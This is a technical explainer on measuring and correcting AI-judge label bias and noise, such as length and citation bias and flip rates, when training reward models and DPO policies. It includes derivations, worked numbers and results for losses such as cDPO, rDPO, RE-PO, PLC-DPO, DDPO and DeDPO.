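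Without human labels, nobody can tell how much of a judge's preference for long answers is bias. Xu and colleagues show why with the model that many correction methods use. Give each answer a quality θ and a feature x, which here is 1 for a long answer and 0 for a short one. The chance that the judge chooses answer a, shown first, over answer b is

P(judge chooses a) = σ(θ_a − θ_b + c(x_a − x_b) + κ)

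where c is the length bias and κ is the preference for the first position. Now add any number δ to the quality of every long answer and subtract δ from c. The two changes cancel, so every probability stays the same. If a judge chooses the long answer 88% of the time with position effects removed, the long answer leads by 2. It could be 2 points better with no bias, or equally good with a bias of 2, or anything in between.

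Collecting more labels from the judge can't show whether its errors are random or systematic. Xu and colleagues tested 48 sets of real verdicts and found that very different values of c fitted each set exactly equally well. Sets with 26 times as many comparisons were no more informative. This follows from the algebra and, as they note, is an old result in the statistics of measurement. The limit doesn't apply to position bias, because the same answer can appear in either position.

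Methods that estimate length bias from the judge's labels alone need an extra assumption, usually that length and quality are unrelated. They then count the judge's whole preference for long answers as bias. In simulations, Xu and colleagues found that this approach helped when length and quality were only weakly correlated and did harm when the correlation was stronger. The correlation at which it began to do harm was between 0.22 and 0.60, depending on the set-up, so developers can't rely on a single cutoff.

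The bias can be measured directly by writing the same content in a short and a long version, so that quality is equal by design and the judge's choice between them measures c. But this shows only the judge's preference, and people may also find the longer version clearer. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) therefore compares human and model preferences on pairs that differ in one feature. Reward models and AI judges preferred the more structured version in 89.5% of cases and the wordier one in 60.1%. Across all features, they disagreed with the human majority in 39.4% of evaluations. For vague language and jargon, the figure was above 50%.

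The other way is to test the correction on trusted labels. Xu and colleagues applied their correction only if it agreed with a small set of such labels at least as well as the uncorrected judge did. In 6,000 simulated decisions for each size of label set, this test allowed a harmful correction twice with five labels and never with ten or more. It was also very cautious, and even with 40 labels it allowed the correction in only 59% of the decisions where length was irrelevant to quality. A verified set of 600 comparisons is large enough for this test, and it also shows directly how much the judge's preference for length exceeds people's.

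### When removing length effects helps or hurts

Xu and colleagues tested a method for removing length effects on three existing datasets. LLMBar has pairs of answers in which one follows the instructions better, and in some subsets the worse answer is designed to look more attractive. SummEval has summaries that people scored. Nectar has seven answers to each prompt, ranked by GPT-4. They measured agreement with the correct labels on LLMBar and used recall for the other two datasets, meaning the share of the best answers that the method placed at the top.

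| Dataset | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| LLMBar, Neighbor subset (misleading) | 0.58 | 0.86 |
| LLMBar, Manual subset (misleading) | 0.63 | 0.80 |
| LLMBar, Natural subset | 0.94 | 0.93 |
| SummEval | 0.52 | 0.43 |
| Nectar | 0.58 | 0.52 |

On the Neighbor subset, the judge (GPT-4o-mini) preferred the longer answer in 40% of pairs, but the longer answer was better in only 13%, so removing the effect of length and formatting helped. On the Natural subset, the figures were 55% and 56%, so there was almost nothing to correct. On SummEval, people gave longer summaries higher scores, so the correction removed a preference the judge shared with them. The same happened on Nectar, although the reference there is GPT-4's preferences rather than people's.

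The correction method varied by dataset, so these results don't show that correction is safe on some datasets and harmful on others. Xu and colleagues fitted the correction to the correct labels on LLMBar, but on SummEval and Nectar they used only the assumption that length and quality are unrelated. A correction fitted to SummEval's human scores could have left most of the length effect in place. The SummEval result also covers only 20 articles.

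The need for a correction also depends on the judge. Xu and colleagues gave 15 judges sets of answers about the Moon in which extra wording added no information. Removing the effect of this wording raised recall by 0.20 to 0.32 for five inexpensive judges, including GPT-4o-mini and Llama-3.1-8B. The correction made no difference for GPT-5.1 or Claude Opus 4.8, which already found all the best answers, though Xu and colleagues tested Opus on only one set. For Claude Haiku 4.5, which slightly preferred the plainer answers, recall fell from 0.93 to 0.87.

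### Instructions that turn real differences into ties

Developers often try to remove a bias by telling the judge to ignore the feature that triggers it. In *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention*, Zhao, Wang and Chen (2026) found that this can also stop the judge from detecting real differences in quality. They studied bias towards citations and source labels. When two answers had the same content, GPT-5.5 chose the one with added citations in 85.8% of cases. With the strictest instruction, it correctly called every one of these pairs a tie.

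The next test used 100 pairs in which both answers were correct, but the one with citations left out a step of the supporting evidence. Two annotators both preferred the complete answer in 91 pairs. The table shows how often each judge chose the complete answer under increasingly strict instructions. Almost all of the judges' other verdicts were ties.

| Instruction | GPT-5.5 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | DeepSeek V4-Flash |
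|---|---|---|---|
| Choose the better answer | 100% | 100% | 99.5% |
| Don't prefer an answer merely because it looks cited | 100% | 97.5% | 96.5% |
| Ignore citation format, length and polish by themselves | 99% | 91% | 82.5% |
| Judge correctness first, then support | 99% | 71.5% | 79% |
| Call it a tie if both final answers are correct | 2% | 11% | 15% |

The last row is unsurprising because its instruction tells the judge to ignore missing evidence. The fourth row is more worrying because Claude and DeepSeek still called more than a fifth of the pairs ties, even though the instruction explicitly allows the judge to use the completeness of the evidence as a tiebreaker. A test of obvious mistakes would not have revealed this problem, because the judges chose the correct answer at least 93% of the time in the tests of correct against wrong answers that Zhao and colleagues report.

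The mildest warning may be enough. In another 100 pairs, which were so close in quality that people mostly called them ties, GPT-5.5 originally chose the slightly worse answer with citations in 50.5% of cases. The warning in the second row reduced this to zero for all three judges and lowered performance on the pairs with a clear difference by at most 3 percentage points.

Ties matter for training because they don't show which answer is better. If the developer drops the tied comparisons, the policy trains on fewer examples of moderate differences in quality. If the developer picks winners at random, about half are wrong. For Claude under the fourth instruction, that would add random flips in about 14% of these comparisons. The instruction may still be worth using if it removes a strong bias, because more labels can make up for random errors.

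Zhao and colleagues recovered most of the lost verdicts by having each judge first turn both answers into plain records of their claims, evidence and gaps, and then compare the records. The three judges chose the complete answer in 97 to 100% of cases, but each comparison cost more than five times as much. The judges may also do part of the judging when they write the records, because they note what evidence is missing.

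A developer who changes the judge's instructions should run the judge on the verified set again. The human labels stay valid, and at the prices Lukassen and colleagues paid, 600 new verdicts cost less than five dollars. The new flip rates show whether the bias has shrunk, and the number of ties shows how many comparisons the judge now leaves undecided.

### Choosing a correction from the pattern of errors

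If the flip rate is about the same in every group, and the same whichever answer people preferred, a single rate describes the judge's errors well enough to use a loss that corrects for that rate alone.

If the judge's errors follow a known feature, the developer needs separate error rates for each group and each direction. In the large-gap comparisons, the judge chose the longer answer 84% of the time. Treating its 30% flip rate as random would give a true share of (0.84 − 0.30) / (1 − 2 × 0.30), or 135%, which is impossible and further from the truth than the uncorrected 84%. The judge's error rate was 5% when humans preferred the longer answer and 67.5% when they preferred the shorter one. With these separate rates, the Rogan-Gladen formula gives 0.165 / 0.275, or 60%, which matches the human labels. An error of one percentage point in the judge's share would change this estimate by 3.6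 points.

Training results support the same conclusion. In *When Human Preferences Flip*, Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025) trained Llama-3.1-8B on data in which 40% of the labels were wrong and the errors depended on features of the answers. With a loss that assumes one flip rate, the model picked the better answer in 64% of test comparisons, about the same as with plain DPO (65%). A loss whose flip rate varied with answer length reached 79%. The test favoured this method because the simulated errors came from the same type of formula that the method fits. The method also uses only the size of the length gap, not which answer is longer. In the running example, it could learn that errors are more common when the gap is large, but not that nearly all of them count against short answers.

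The hardest case is a judge whose errors show no visible pattern. They may be random, or they may follow a feature that the developer hasn't measured. Running the judge again helps to distinguish the two, because errors caused by randomness in its output should mostly change from run to run. In one test by Xu, Zeng and colleagues, GPT-4o-mini changed only 8% of its verdicts when asked again. If most of the 132 errors recur, something in the comparisons is causing them, and a single flip rate may be the wrong description. It is then safer to use a method that relies directly on the difference between human and AI labels, without modeling why the judge errs.

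## Building an estimated flip rate into the training loss

If the judge's errors look random, the developer can keep every AI label and change the training loss to allow for the measured flip rate, which is 22% in the running example.

The ordinary reward-model and DPO losses both have the form ℓ(z) = −log σ(z), where the margin z is how far the model being trained scores the marked answer above the other. Reversing the label changes the sign of z, and the loss becomes

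ℓ(−z) = ℓ(z) + z

The corrections below combine these two quantities.

### The conservative loss

A simple way to allow for errors is to treat every label as 78% right and 22% wrong. Eric Mitchell proposed this in a 2023 note as conservative DPO (cDPO):

cDPO loss = (1 − ε)·ℓ(z) + ε·ℓ(−z)

This is a form of label smoothing, an older technique that makes training labels less certain. The loss is lowest where σ(z) = 1 − ε, so at a flip rate of 22%, training stops widening the margin once the model gives the marked answer a 78% chance, a margin of 1.27. The ordinary loss keeps falling as the margin grows, so a model that memorises its training data can become almost certain of a wrong label.

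But smoothing doesn't cancel the flips. Suppose one answer leads by 2 points, so people choose it 88% of the time. After 22% of labels are flipped at random, they favour it only 71% of the time, and ordinary training learns a lead of 0.9. The conservative loss has the same effect as randomly flipping another 22% of the labels, which lowers the share to 62% and the learned lead to 0.5. Ray Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024) identified this bias in *Provably Robust DPO* and proposed a loss that removes it.

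### The robust loss and its proof

Their robust loss (rDPO) subtracts the reversed loss instead of adding it:

rDPO loss = [(1 − ε)·ℓ(z) − ε·ℓ(−z)] / (1 − 2ε)

At a flip rate of 22%, the weights are 0.78/0.56 = 1.39 and 0.22/0.56 = 0.39. The developer takes 1.39 times the loss for the judge's label and subtracts 0.39 times the loss for the opposite label.

The proof takes a few lines. Write C for the ordinary loss under the correct label and R for the ordinary loss under the reversed one. With probability 1 − ε, the judge is right and the rDPO loss is [(1 − ε)C − εR] / (1 − 2ε). With probability ε, the judge is wrong, and C and R swap places. The average is

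{(1 − ε)[(1 − ε)C − εR] + ε[(1 − ε)R − εC]} / (1 − 2ε)

The terms in R cancel, leaving C · [(1 − ε)² − ε²] / (1 − 2ε). Since (1 − ε)² − ε² = 1 − 2ε, the average is exactly C. For example, suppose 78% of labels are correct and the model scores the better answer 2 points higher. A correct label then gives an rDPO loss of −0.66 and a wrong label gives 2.91. The average is 0.13, the same as the ordinary loss for a correct label.

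For a reward model, the same loss is

[−(1 − ε)·log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)) + ε·log σ(r(x, y_l) − r(x, y_w))] / (1 − 2ε)

The developer then trains the policy against this reward model as usual.

### Gradient weights

Each training step raises the score of the marked answer relative to the other. The size of the push is proportional to a weight, which is 1 − σ(z) for DPO. Ray Chowdhury and colleagues show that cDPO subtracts ε from this weight and rDPO adds ε/(1 − 2ε). At a flip rate of 22%, the weights are:

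| Loss | Marked answer ahead by 2 | Answers level | Marked answer behind by 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.12 | 0.50 | 0.88 |
| cDPO | −0.10 | 0.28 | 0.66 |
| rDPO | 0.51 | 0.89 | 1.27 |

rDPO pushes harder than DPO towards every label, including the wrong ones. This works because correct labels are more common. If the better answer already leads by 2, correct labels push its lead up with a weight of 0.51 in 78% of cases, and wrong labels push it down with a weight of 1.27 in the other 22%. The net push is 0.12 upwards, exactly what DPO would give with only correct labels. With DPO on the noisy labels, the net push is 0.10 downwards, so the lead shrinks.

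### What the theory guarantees

Ray Chowdhury and colleagues also proved a limit on how far the trained policy can be from the best one. With n comparisons and d adjustable parameters, the error is at most of the order

1/(1 − 2ε) · √(d/n)

At a flip rate of 22%, the first factor is 1.8, so reaching the same limit takes about 3.2 times as many comparisons as with clean labels. At 40%, the factor is 5 and it takes 25 times as many.

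The result holds for log-linear policies, which correspond to training only the last layer of a language model. For a full neural network, the bound includes a term that doesn't shrink with more data. The proof also requires that labels flip at random at a known rate and that the starting model's answers vary enough to reveal what people want. *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?* studies DPO and similar losses after a limited number of training steps, which is closer to how developers train.

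### Early experiments and later results

Ray Chowdhury and colleagues first tested rDPO on film reviews from IMDb. They trained GPT-2 Large, a small model from 2019, to continue each review in a positive tone, and used a sentiment classifier to supply the true reward. They flipped 40% of the labels at random. After 1,000 training steps on these noisy labels, the average reward was 0.99 for rDPO, 0.88 for DPO and 0.83 for cDPO. DPO on clean labels also reached 0.99. When they trained a separate reward model instead, the reward was 0.94 with the robust loss, 0.87 with the conservative loss and 0.78 with the ordinary loss.

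They then used Anthropic's helpful-harmless dataset, whose true flip rate they didn't know. They tried assumed rates of 10, 20, 30 and 40% and kept 10%, which gave the best accuracy on held-out labels. With Llama-2-7B, rDPO improved the win rate against the dataset's preferred answers by 51.2% over the starting model, compared with 45.8% for DPO and 39.2% for cDPO.

Choosing the rate by cross-validation takes a training run for each candidate rate, and the held-out labels probably contain the same kinds of errors as the training labels. The best-performing rate may also differ from the real flip rate, because changing the rate also changes the size of each training update. A verified set measures the flip rate directly, without any training runs.

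rDPO did less well in later tests. In *RE-PO*, Cao, Xu and colleagues (2025) trained Llama-3-8B on existing preference data without flipping any labels. On AlpacaEval 2, where a language model compares answers, rDPO gave a length-adjusted win rate of 37.3%, compared with 40.8% for DPO. With Mistral-7B, the two methods scored almost the same.

The type of error also matters. Xu, Ye and colleagues, whose Llama-3.1-8B test showed little benefit from a single flip rate, also trained the much smaller Pythia-1B on labels whose errors depended on the answers. With 10% of labels wrong, the rDPO model identified the better answer in 65.9% of test comparisons, compared with 61.8% for DPO. With 40% wrong, rDPO fell to 47.7% and DPO to 51.9%. A correction for random flips can't cancel errors that all point in the same direction, and its larger updates can reinforce them.

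### What a wrong flip rate does

Suppose that the true flip rate is ε but the developer assumes a. The same calculation as in the proof gives an average loss of

(1 − ε − a)/(1 − 2a) · C + (ε − a)/(1 − 2a) · R

If the assumed flip rate a is below the true rate ε, training behaves as if labels were still flipped at a rate of (ε − a)/(1 − 2a). With a true rate of 22% and an assumed rate of 18.7%, the lower end of the interval from 600 verified comparisons, the remaining rate is 5.3%, so the correction still removes most of the noise.

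If a is too high, the weight on R becomes negative. Since R = C + z and the two weights add up to one, the average loss can also be written as

C + (ε − a)/(1 − 2a) · z

where z is now the margin in favour of the correct answer. As this margin grows, C approaches zero while the second term keeps falling. The loss therefore has no minimum, and training keeps widening the margin. At an assumed rate of 25.3%, the upper end of the interval, each extra point of margin eventually lowers the loss by 0.067.

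This calculation assumes that people always prefer the same answer. If they are divided, slightly overestimating the flip rate makes the preferred answer's learned lead too large, but not infinite. The table shows the learned lead for an answer with a true lead of 2 if the real flip rate is 22% and the developer assumes the lower or upper end of the 95% interval.

| Verified comparisons | Assumed rate, lower end | Learned lead | Assumed rate, upper end | Learned lead |
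|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 13.9% | 1.4 | 30.1% | grows without limit |
| 600 | 18.7% | 1.7 | 25.3% | 2.6 |
| 2,000 | 20.2% | 1.8 | 23.8% | 2.3 |

Without any correction, the learned lead would be 0.9. An estimate from only 100 verified comparisons still improves on this if it is too low, but it can make training unstable if it is too high. Even with 600, a rate at the upper end of the estimate's range makes the learned lead grow without limit on comparisons where more than 94% of people agree. A developer who is unsure of the rate should therefore assume one slightly below the estimate.

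Using the correct flip rate doesn't completely remove the danger, because the proof applies to averages over many labels. Most comparisons in the pool have only one label, and the rDPO loss on that label is ℓ(z) − 0.39z, which also falls without limit as z grows. A large model trained for several passes over the data could memorise the labels, including the wrong ones, and keep widening its margins. Training for a single pass reduces this risk.

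### A loss that stays bounded

Another loss avoids the problem by correcting the model's prediction. The developer calculates how likely the judge is to give the observed label, allowing for flips, and takes the negative logarithm:

noisy-label loss = −log[(1 − ε)·σ(z) + ε·σ(−z)]

At a flip rate of 22%, this loss lies between 0.25 and 1.51. Ray Chowdhury and colleagues considered it but preferred rDPO because this loss, averaged over noisy labels, doesn't equal the clean loss. The two don't have to be equal as long as the same model minimizes both, and Xu, Ye and colleagues prove that it does if the flip rates are correct. The average noisy-label loss is lowest when the predicted share of labels for each answer matches the actual share, and only the true preference probabilities give this match.

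The two losses differ most when the model scores the marked answer far below the other answer. When the marked answer is 2 points behind, the gradient weight is 1.27 for rDPO but only 0.21 for the noisy-label loss, whose weight shrinks towards zero as the gap grows. A few badly wrong labels therefore do less damage under the noisy-label loss, but the model also learns less from a correct label when its own scores are badly wrong.

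In *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) derived a loss that differs from this one only by a constant. They proved that overestimating the flip rate doesn't change the best solution if people always prefer the same answer, because the model should then be as certain as possible anyway. When people are divided, an overestimate exaggerates the more popular answer's lead, as it does with rDPO. Wang and colleagues argue that the true rate is unobservable in practice and treat it as a setting to tune, but a verified set makes it measurable.

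### Two flip rates for a judge with a length bias

For the judge with a length bias, the loss needs both error rates from the large-gap comparisons: ε_L = 5% when people prefer the longer answer and ε_S = 67.5% when they prefer the shorter one. Write L for the ordinary loss if the longer answer carries the "better" label and S for the loss if the shorter one does. The corrected loss depends on which answer the judge picked:

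judge picks the longer answer: [(1 − ε_S)·L − ε_L·S] / (1 − ε_L − ε_S)

judge picks the shorter answer: [(1 − ε_L)·S − ε_S·L] / (1 − ε_L − ε_S)

Natarajan and colleagues published this form in 2013 for classifiers trained on noisy labels. The proof is the same as before. On average, the terms in S cancel when people prefer the longer answer, leaving L, and the terms in L cancel when they prefer the shorter one, leaving S. If the two flip rates are equal, the formula becomes rDPO.

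In the example, a label for the longer answer gives 1.18·L − 0.18·S, and a label for the shorter answer gives 3.45·S − 2.45·L. Each of the rarer labels for shorter answers therefore counts for much more. With the judge's 336 labels for longer answers and 64 for shorter ones, the weights add up to 240 on L and 160 on S, which match the numbers of human labels.

Like the Rogan-Gladen formula, this correction amplifies noise by a factor of 1/(1 − 0.05 − 0.675), or about 3.6. With a single flip rate of 22%, the factor would be 1.8. Even if the developer knew both error rates exactly, they would need about seven times as many corrected AI labels as human labels to estimate how often people prefer the longer answer.

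Uncertainty about the error rates matters more. The interval for the 67.5% runs from 59.9% to 74.3%. If the developer assumed 59.9%, the corrected labels would favour longer answers 69% of the time, instead of the true 60%. Assuming 74.3% would lower that to 47%, and the model would learn a slight preference for shorter answers. To use this correction safely, the developer needs more verified comparisons with a large length gap, especially ones where people prefer the shorter answer.

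Some uneven errors can be modeled with one flip rate instead of two. *On Symmetric Losses for Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* argues that developers can effectively treat asymmetric noise as symmetric. This works for position bias. If the judge errs more often when the second answer is better, showing the answers in random order gives both answers the same average flip rate. Random order doesn't help with length bias, because the longer answer is longer in either position.

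### Estimating reliability with RE-PO

Other methods need no verified labels. They use the predictions of the model being trained to infer which labels are wrong, so they work only if the model is right in enough of the cases where the judge is wrong.

RE-PO, the method of Cao and colleagues, uses expectation-maximization, which alternates between estimating which labels are correct and training the model on those estimates. For each comparison, it first calculates the probability w that the label is correct:

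w = ηp / [ηp + (1 − η)(1 − p)]

Here p is the probability that the current model gives to the marked answer, and η is the judge's reliability, or one minus its flip rate. The model trains on w·ℓ(z) + (1 − w)·ℓ(−z), and the average of w becomes the new estimate of η. In practice, RE-PO updates η gradually after each batch. If η is 0.78, w is 0.96 when the model favours the marked answer by 2 points and 0.32 when it favours the other answer by 2 points. A w of 0.32 would push a model with no preference between the two towards the unmarked answer. For a fixed η, the gradients are identical to those of the noisy-label loss.

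Cao and colleagues prove that the estimate of η converges to the true reliability if the model's preference probabilities already match people's. DPO starts far from this condition because the policy and the reference model are identical at first, so p is 50% for every comparison and w equals the η the developer chose. The estimate can improve only as the model trains on the same noisy labels.

The starting value of η therefore affects the result. With Mistral-7B, RE-PO raised the length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 28.5% to 35.5% when η started at 0.9, but only to 31 to 31.4% when it started at 0.55, 0.75 or 0.99. A developer with a verified set could estimate η directly from it (0.78 in the example) and hold it fixed.

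RE-PO can recover the flip rate when the errors are random. Cao and colleagues added different amounts of artificial noise to a dataset, and the estimated reliability closely followed the true value. RE-PO can also estimate a separate reliability for each labeller. On MultiPref, a dataset with labels from 227 people, this raised Llama-3-8B's length-adjusted win rate from 36.7% to 41.1%. A developer with several AI judges could use RE-PO to estimate the reliability of each one.

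Systematic errors are harder because the model can learn the judge's bias. In the length example, the judge picks the longer answer in 84% of the large-gap comparisons. Suppose the model has learned only this pattern and η is 0.78. RE-PO then gives labels favoring the longer answer a 95% chance of being correct, although only 68% are, and labels favoring the shorter answer a 40% chance, although 81% are. Training would mostly push against the labels favoring the shorter answer, even though they are more reliable. Comparing w with the human labels in the verified set would reveal this problem.

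### Letting the flip rate vary between comparisons

The instance-dependent loss of Xu, Ye and colleagues is the noisy-label loss with a separate flip rate for each comparison. A logistic regression predicts this rate from six features: the average and the difference of the two answers' lengths, their log-probabilities under the policy, and their rewards implied by the policy. After a warm-up, training alternates between updating the regression and updating the policy. If the predicted rate is above 50%, the gradient reverses and pushes the policy towards the answer the judge rejected.

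Like Llama-3.1-8B, Pythia-1B benefited from this loss. With 40% wrong labels, it identified the better answer in 70.8% of test comparisons, compared with 51.9% when trained with DPO. Without added errors, its accuracy was still higher than with DPO (73.1% against 68.2%), but its win rate was no better (66.9% against 67.0%). In a test with 20% wrong labels, leaving out the warm-up lowered accuracy from 98.6% to 85.0%.

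The developer has to choose features that explain the errors. The proof that the regression converges to the right answer also assumes that the policy already predicts people's preferences correctly. With verified labels, the developer could avoid that second assumption by fitting the regression directly to the 600 known agreements and disagreements. The developer could also let the error rate depend on whether people preferred the longer or the shorter answer. With only 132 errors, the regression could support only a few features.

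### Treating labels as correct, reversed or tied

*PLC-DPO* (Cho, Ahn and Yun, 2026) adds the possibility that neither answer is clearly better. The method compares the policy's margin on each comparison with a running average of recent margins. A margin far above the average counts as evidence that the label is correct, one far below it as evidence of a flip, and one near it as evidence of a tie. The method turns this evidence into three weights that add up to one, and uses them to mix the ordinary loss, the reversed loss and a third loss that pulls the margin towards zero. Training starts with plain DPO and applies the correction later, mainly where one of the three weights is clearly the largest.

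They compared PLC-DPO with several other methods across 57 combinations of dataset, model and benchmark, using a reward model to decide which answers were better. Two of the other methods limit the influence of suspicious labels. Dr. DPO gives less weight to comparisons with a high loss. *ROPO*, by Liang, Chen and colleagues, combines a noise-tolerant loss with filtering and generates new answers to make up for the comparisons it removes.

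| Method | Average win rate against DPO | Lowest result |
|---|---|---|
| PLC-DPO | 60.5% | 41.2% |
| Dr. DPO | 50.3% | 37.6% |
| RE-PO | 49.2% | 36.5% |
| ROPO | 46.7% | 12.7% |

ROPO's results varied widely around its average. It won 59.6% of comparisons after training on UltraFeedback but only 34.6% after training on Nectar. RE-PO did no better than DPO here, although it had improved on DPO in its developers' tests, so its benefit seems to depend on the set-up. The study also includes a method called rDPO, but the source cited for it describes a length penalty for DPO, so the rDPO results may be irrelevant to flip-rate correction.

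PLC-DPO's main advantage may be in handling ties. When Cho, Ahn and Yun replaced 30% of the training data with pairs of equally good answers and labelled them at random, PLC-DPO won 68.5% of comparisons against DPO trained on the same data. RE-PO, which must treat every label as either right or wrong, won 51.6%.

Its ability to find reversed labels is less certain. When 20% of labels were flipped at random, the average flip weight was 0.47 for flipped labels and 0.20 for unflipped ones. But in a separate test of what Cho, Ahn and Yun call hard-pair corruption, flipped labels had the lower average at low flip rates. With 5% flips, the averages were 0.07 for flipped labels and 0.28 for unflipped ones. Flipped labels had the higher average only when the rate reached 30%. Some of the unflipped labels were probably wrong to begin with, but this is unlikely to explain such a large gap at 5%.

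The method also can't measure the overall flip rate, because it compares each margin with the average, and some comparisons always fall well below the average even if every label is correct. Cho, Ahn and Yun acknowledge that the margins can also be unreliable if the policy and the reference model share the same systematic errors. A developer with a verified set could check whether labels with high flip weights are wrong, and adjust the method's starting weights until the average flip weight is close to 22%.

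## Correcting the loss with the gap between human and AI labels

Flip-rate corrections are only as good as their description of the judge's errors. Residual correction needs no such description. It trains on the judge's labels and uses the verified set to measure how far those labels shift the loss:

corrected loss = (average AI-label loss in the pool) + (average of human-label loss − AI-label loss in the verified set)

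Both losses are the ordinary DPO or reward-model loss, and they differ only in whether the answer labeled as preferred is the judge's choice or people's. The formula applies prediction-powered inference to a loss instead of a proportion.

Zhu, Ding and colleagues (2023), in *Doubly Robust Self-Training*, proposed this loss for training image-recognition models and showed that its formula differs only slightly from simply mixing the two kinds of labels. Mixing also replaces the AI label with the human one on each verified comparison, but it divides the resulting change in the loss by the number of all comparisons instead of the number of verified ones. With 600 verified comparisons among 100,000, mixing therefore applies only 0.6% of the correction needed for the judge's errors.

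### Why the corrected loss is unbiased

For any fixed model, let A be its expected loss under the AI judge's labels and H its expected loss under human labels, for a comparison drawn at random from the pool. The first term of the corrected loss has expected value A. In the verified set, the human-label loss has expected value H and the AI-label loss has expected value A, because these comparisons come from the same pool. The corrected loss therefore has expected value A + H − A = H.

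The proof assumes that the verified set is drawn at random and that the human labels are accurate. It holds whether the judge errs at random, favours long answers or follows an unmeasured feature. If some comparisons were more likely to be checked than others, inverse-probability weights correct the second term. The proof also holds for the gradient.

The identity ℓ(−z) = ℓ(z) + z shows what the correction does during training. Let z be the model's margin in favour of the answer the judge marked. Where people agree with the judge, the two losses are equal and cancel. Where they disagree, the difference is ℓ(−z) − ℓ(z) = z. So the corrected loss is

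(average of ℓ(z) in the pool) + (1/m) · (sum of z over the verified comparisons that the judge got wrong)

where m is the number of verified comparisons. In the running example, the second term adds up the margins on the 132 mistakes and divides by 600. Training lowers these margins, and whatever the mistakes have in common spreads to the rest of the pool.

In the 400 comparisons with a large length gap, the judge made 108 mistakes that favour the longer answer and 12 that favour the shorter one. The correction therefore subtracts 96/400, or 24 points, from the rate at which the labels favour the longer answer. The judge picks the longer answer 84% of the time, so the corrected loss behaves as if the labels favoured it 60% of the time, which matches how often people chose it. The margin of error is 4.8 points. The correction with two flip rates also gave 60%, but with much more uncertainty.

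However, 400 human labels used without the judge also have a margin of 4.8 points, so the judge's labels add nothing here because the judge is wrong too often. In the 200 comparisons with similar lengths, where the judge errs 6% of the time, residual correction gives a margin of 3.4 points, compared with 6.9 for the human labels alone if people are evenly split. The correction's variance per verified comparison is close to the flip rate, while a human label's variance is at most 0.25, so the 25% limit for plain PPI applies here too. The limit is lower if people mostly agree.

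### DDPO and answers from different models

In *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback*, Xia, Xia and colleagues (2026) applied residual correction to language models and called the method debiased DPO (DDPO). They also covered the case where different models wrote the answers in the pool and the verified set, for example because the human labels come from an older public dataset. The AI-label losses in the two sets then have different averages and no longer cancel.

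DDPO restores the balance by multiplying each verified comparison's correction by a density ratio:

w = [π_pool(y₁ | x) / π_ver(y₁ | x)] · [π_pool(y₂ | x) / π_ver(y₂ | x)]

Here π_pool is the model that wrote the answers in the pool, and π_ver is the model that wrote those in the verified set. If π_pool is twice as likely as π_ver to write each of the two answers in a comparison, that comparison has a weight of four. A developer who doesn't have the older model must estimate its probabilities using data separate from the comparisons being weighted.

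These weights become extreme for long answers, because the probability of an answer is a product over all its tokens. *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* (2026) measured the ratio between an answer's probabilities before and after the model received feedback on a first attempt at competition mathematics problems. The logarithm of the ratio averaged 0.13 per token but 142 per answer, a factor of more than 10⁶¹. Ordinary answers are shorter, but at 0.13 per token, 200 tokens still give a factor of over 100 billion. DDPO multiplies two such ratios, so one verified comparison would decide the whole correction.

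Developers can make the weights less extreme, but doing so adds some bias. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes raising each weight to a power between 0 and 1, which pulls the weights towards 1. It also describes dividing by a mixture of the two models' probabilities, which keeps every ratio to at most 2 if the mixture is equal. Neither method corrects for a difference in prompts, which the DDPO weights do not account for. A verified set drawn from the training pool needs none of these corrections, because every weight is then exactly 1.

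### What the DDPO error bound says

Xia and colleagues compare the average reward of the best possible policy with that of the policy DDPO trains. They prove that the gap is at most of the order

(1/(βc)) · [√(v/n) + √(vν/m) + √ν · (error in the density ratios)]

The first term is the sampling error from the n AI-labelled comparisons, which shrinks as the pool grows; v measures how flexible the policy is. The second term is the sampling error of the correction. It depends on m and on ν, the rate at which the judge and people disagree, and a larger pool doesn't reduce it. The third term is zero when the developer knows the density ratios or doesn't need any. The factor in front of these terms depends on the penalty strength β and on c, a lower limit on the reference model's probabilities and on the weights.

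At a disagreement rate of 22%, comparing the variances directly (0.22 against 0.25) shows that 600 verified comparisons give about the same error as 680 human labels used alone. The error bound gives a far too optimistic estimate of about 2,700 labels because it leaves out constants. That estimate comes from multiplying the error with human labels alone, which is of the order √(v/m), by √ν, or 0.47.

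The assumption about ν is also stronger than Xia and colleagues suggest when they call it mild for a judge trained on good human data. It limits the chance of disagreement on every comparison, and even a judge that always picks the majority's choice disagrees with some individual votes, so ν can be small only where people are nearly unanimous. The limit c is also a problem, because a 100-token answer whose tokens each have a probability of one half has a total probability of about 10⁻³⁰, and the bound divides by a number no larger than that. The formula shows which quantities matter, but a developer can't use it to calculate how many labels to buy.

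### The multiplier in DeDPO

*DeDPO* (Pham, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) develops the same correction for text-to-image models. It rewrites the method as ordinary training with changed labels, which makes the correction's main practical weakness easy to see.

Let g be the judge's label and h the human one, each 1 if the first answer (or image) is better and 0 if the second is. The loss is linear in the label, so the three averages in the corrected loss collapse into one average over all comparisons. An unchecked comparison keeps the target g. A verified one gets the target

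g + (total / verified) · (h − g)

The target is still g when the two labels agree, but it falls outside the range from 0 to 1 when they disagree. With a quarter of the comparisons verified, the multiplier is 4, so a comparison that the judge wrongly labelled 0 gets a target of 4, and one that it wrongly labelled 1 gets a target of −3. In the running example, the multiplier is 100,000/600, or about 167, and the targets are about 167 and −166.

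The gradient is the difference between the model's predicted probability and the target. For a model with no preference yet, the gradient has a size of 0.5 for an ordinary comparison and about 166 for a corrected one. In a batch of 128, a single corrected comparison outweighs the other 127 combined, even if they all push the other way. Only about one batch in six contains such a comparison, so most training steps follow the judge without any correction and a few move sharply in the opposite direction. The gradient is correct on average but varies widely from step to step. Gradient clipping, a common safeguard that limits the size of each update, makes this worse because it mostly shrinks the updates from batches that contain a correction, which reintroduces the judge's bias.

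A more even schedule draws both verified and unchecked comparisons for every batch, for example 64 of each. Every batch then contains about 14 of the judge's mistakes, with moderate weights. But training uses each verified comparison about 166 times during one pass over the pool, so the model may memorise them. As with rDPO, the loss has no lower limit, so a model that memorises the judge's 132 mistakes can keep lowering the loss without learning anything about the other comparisons.

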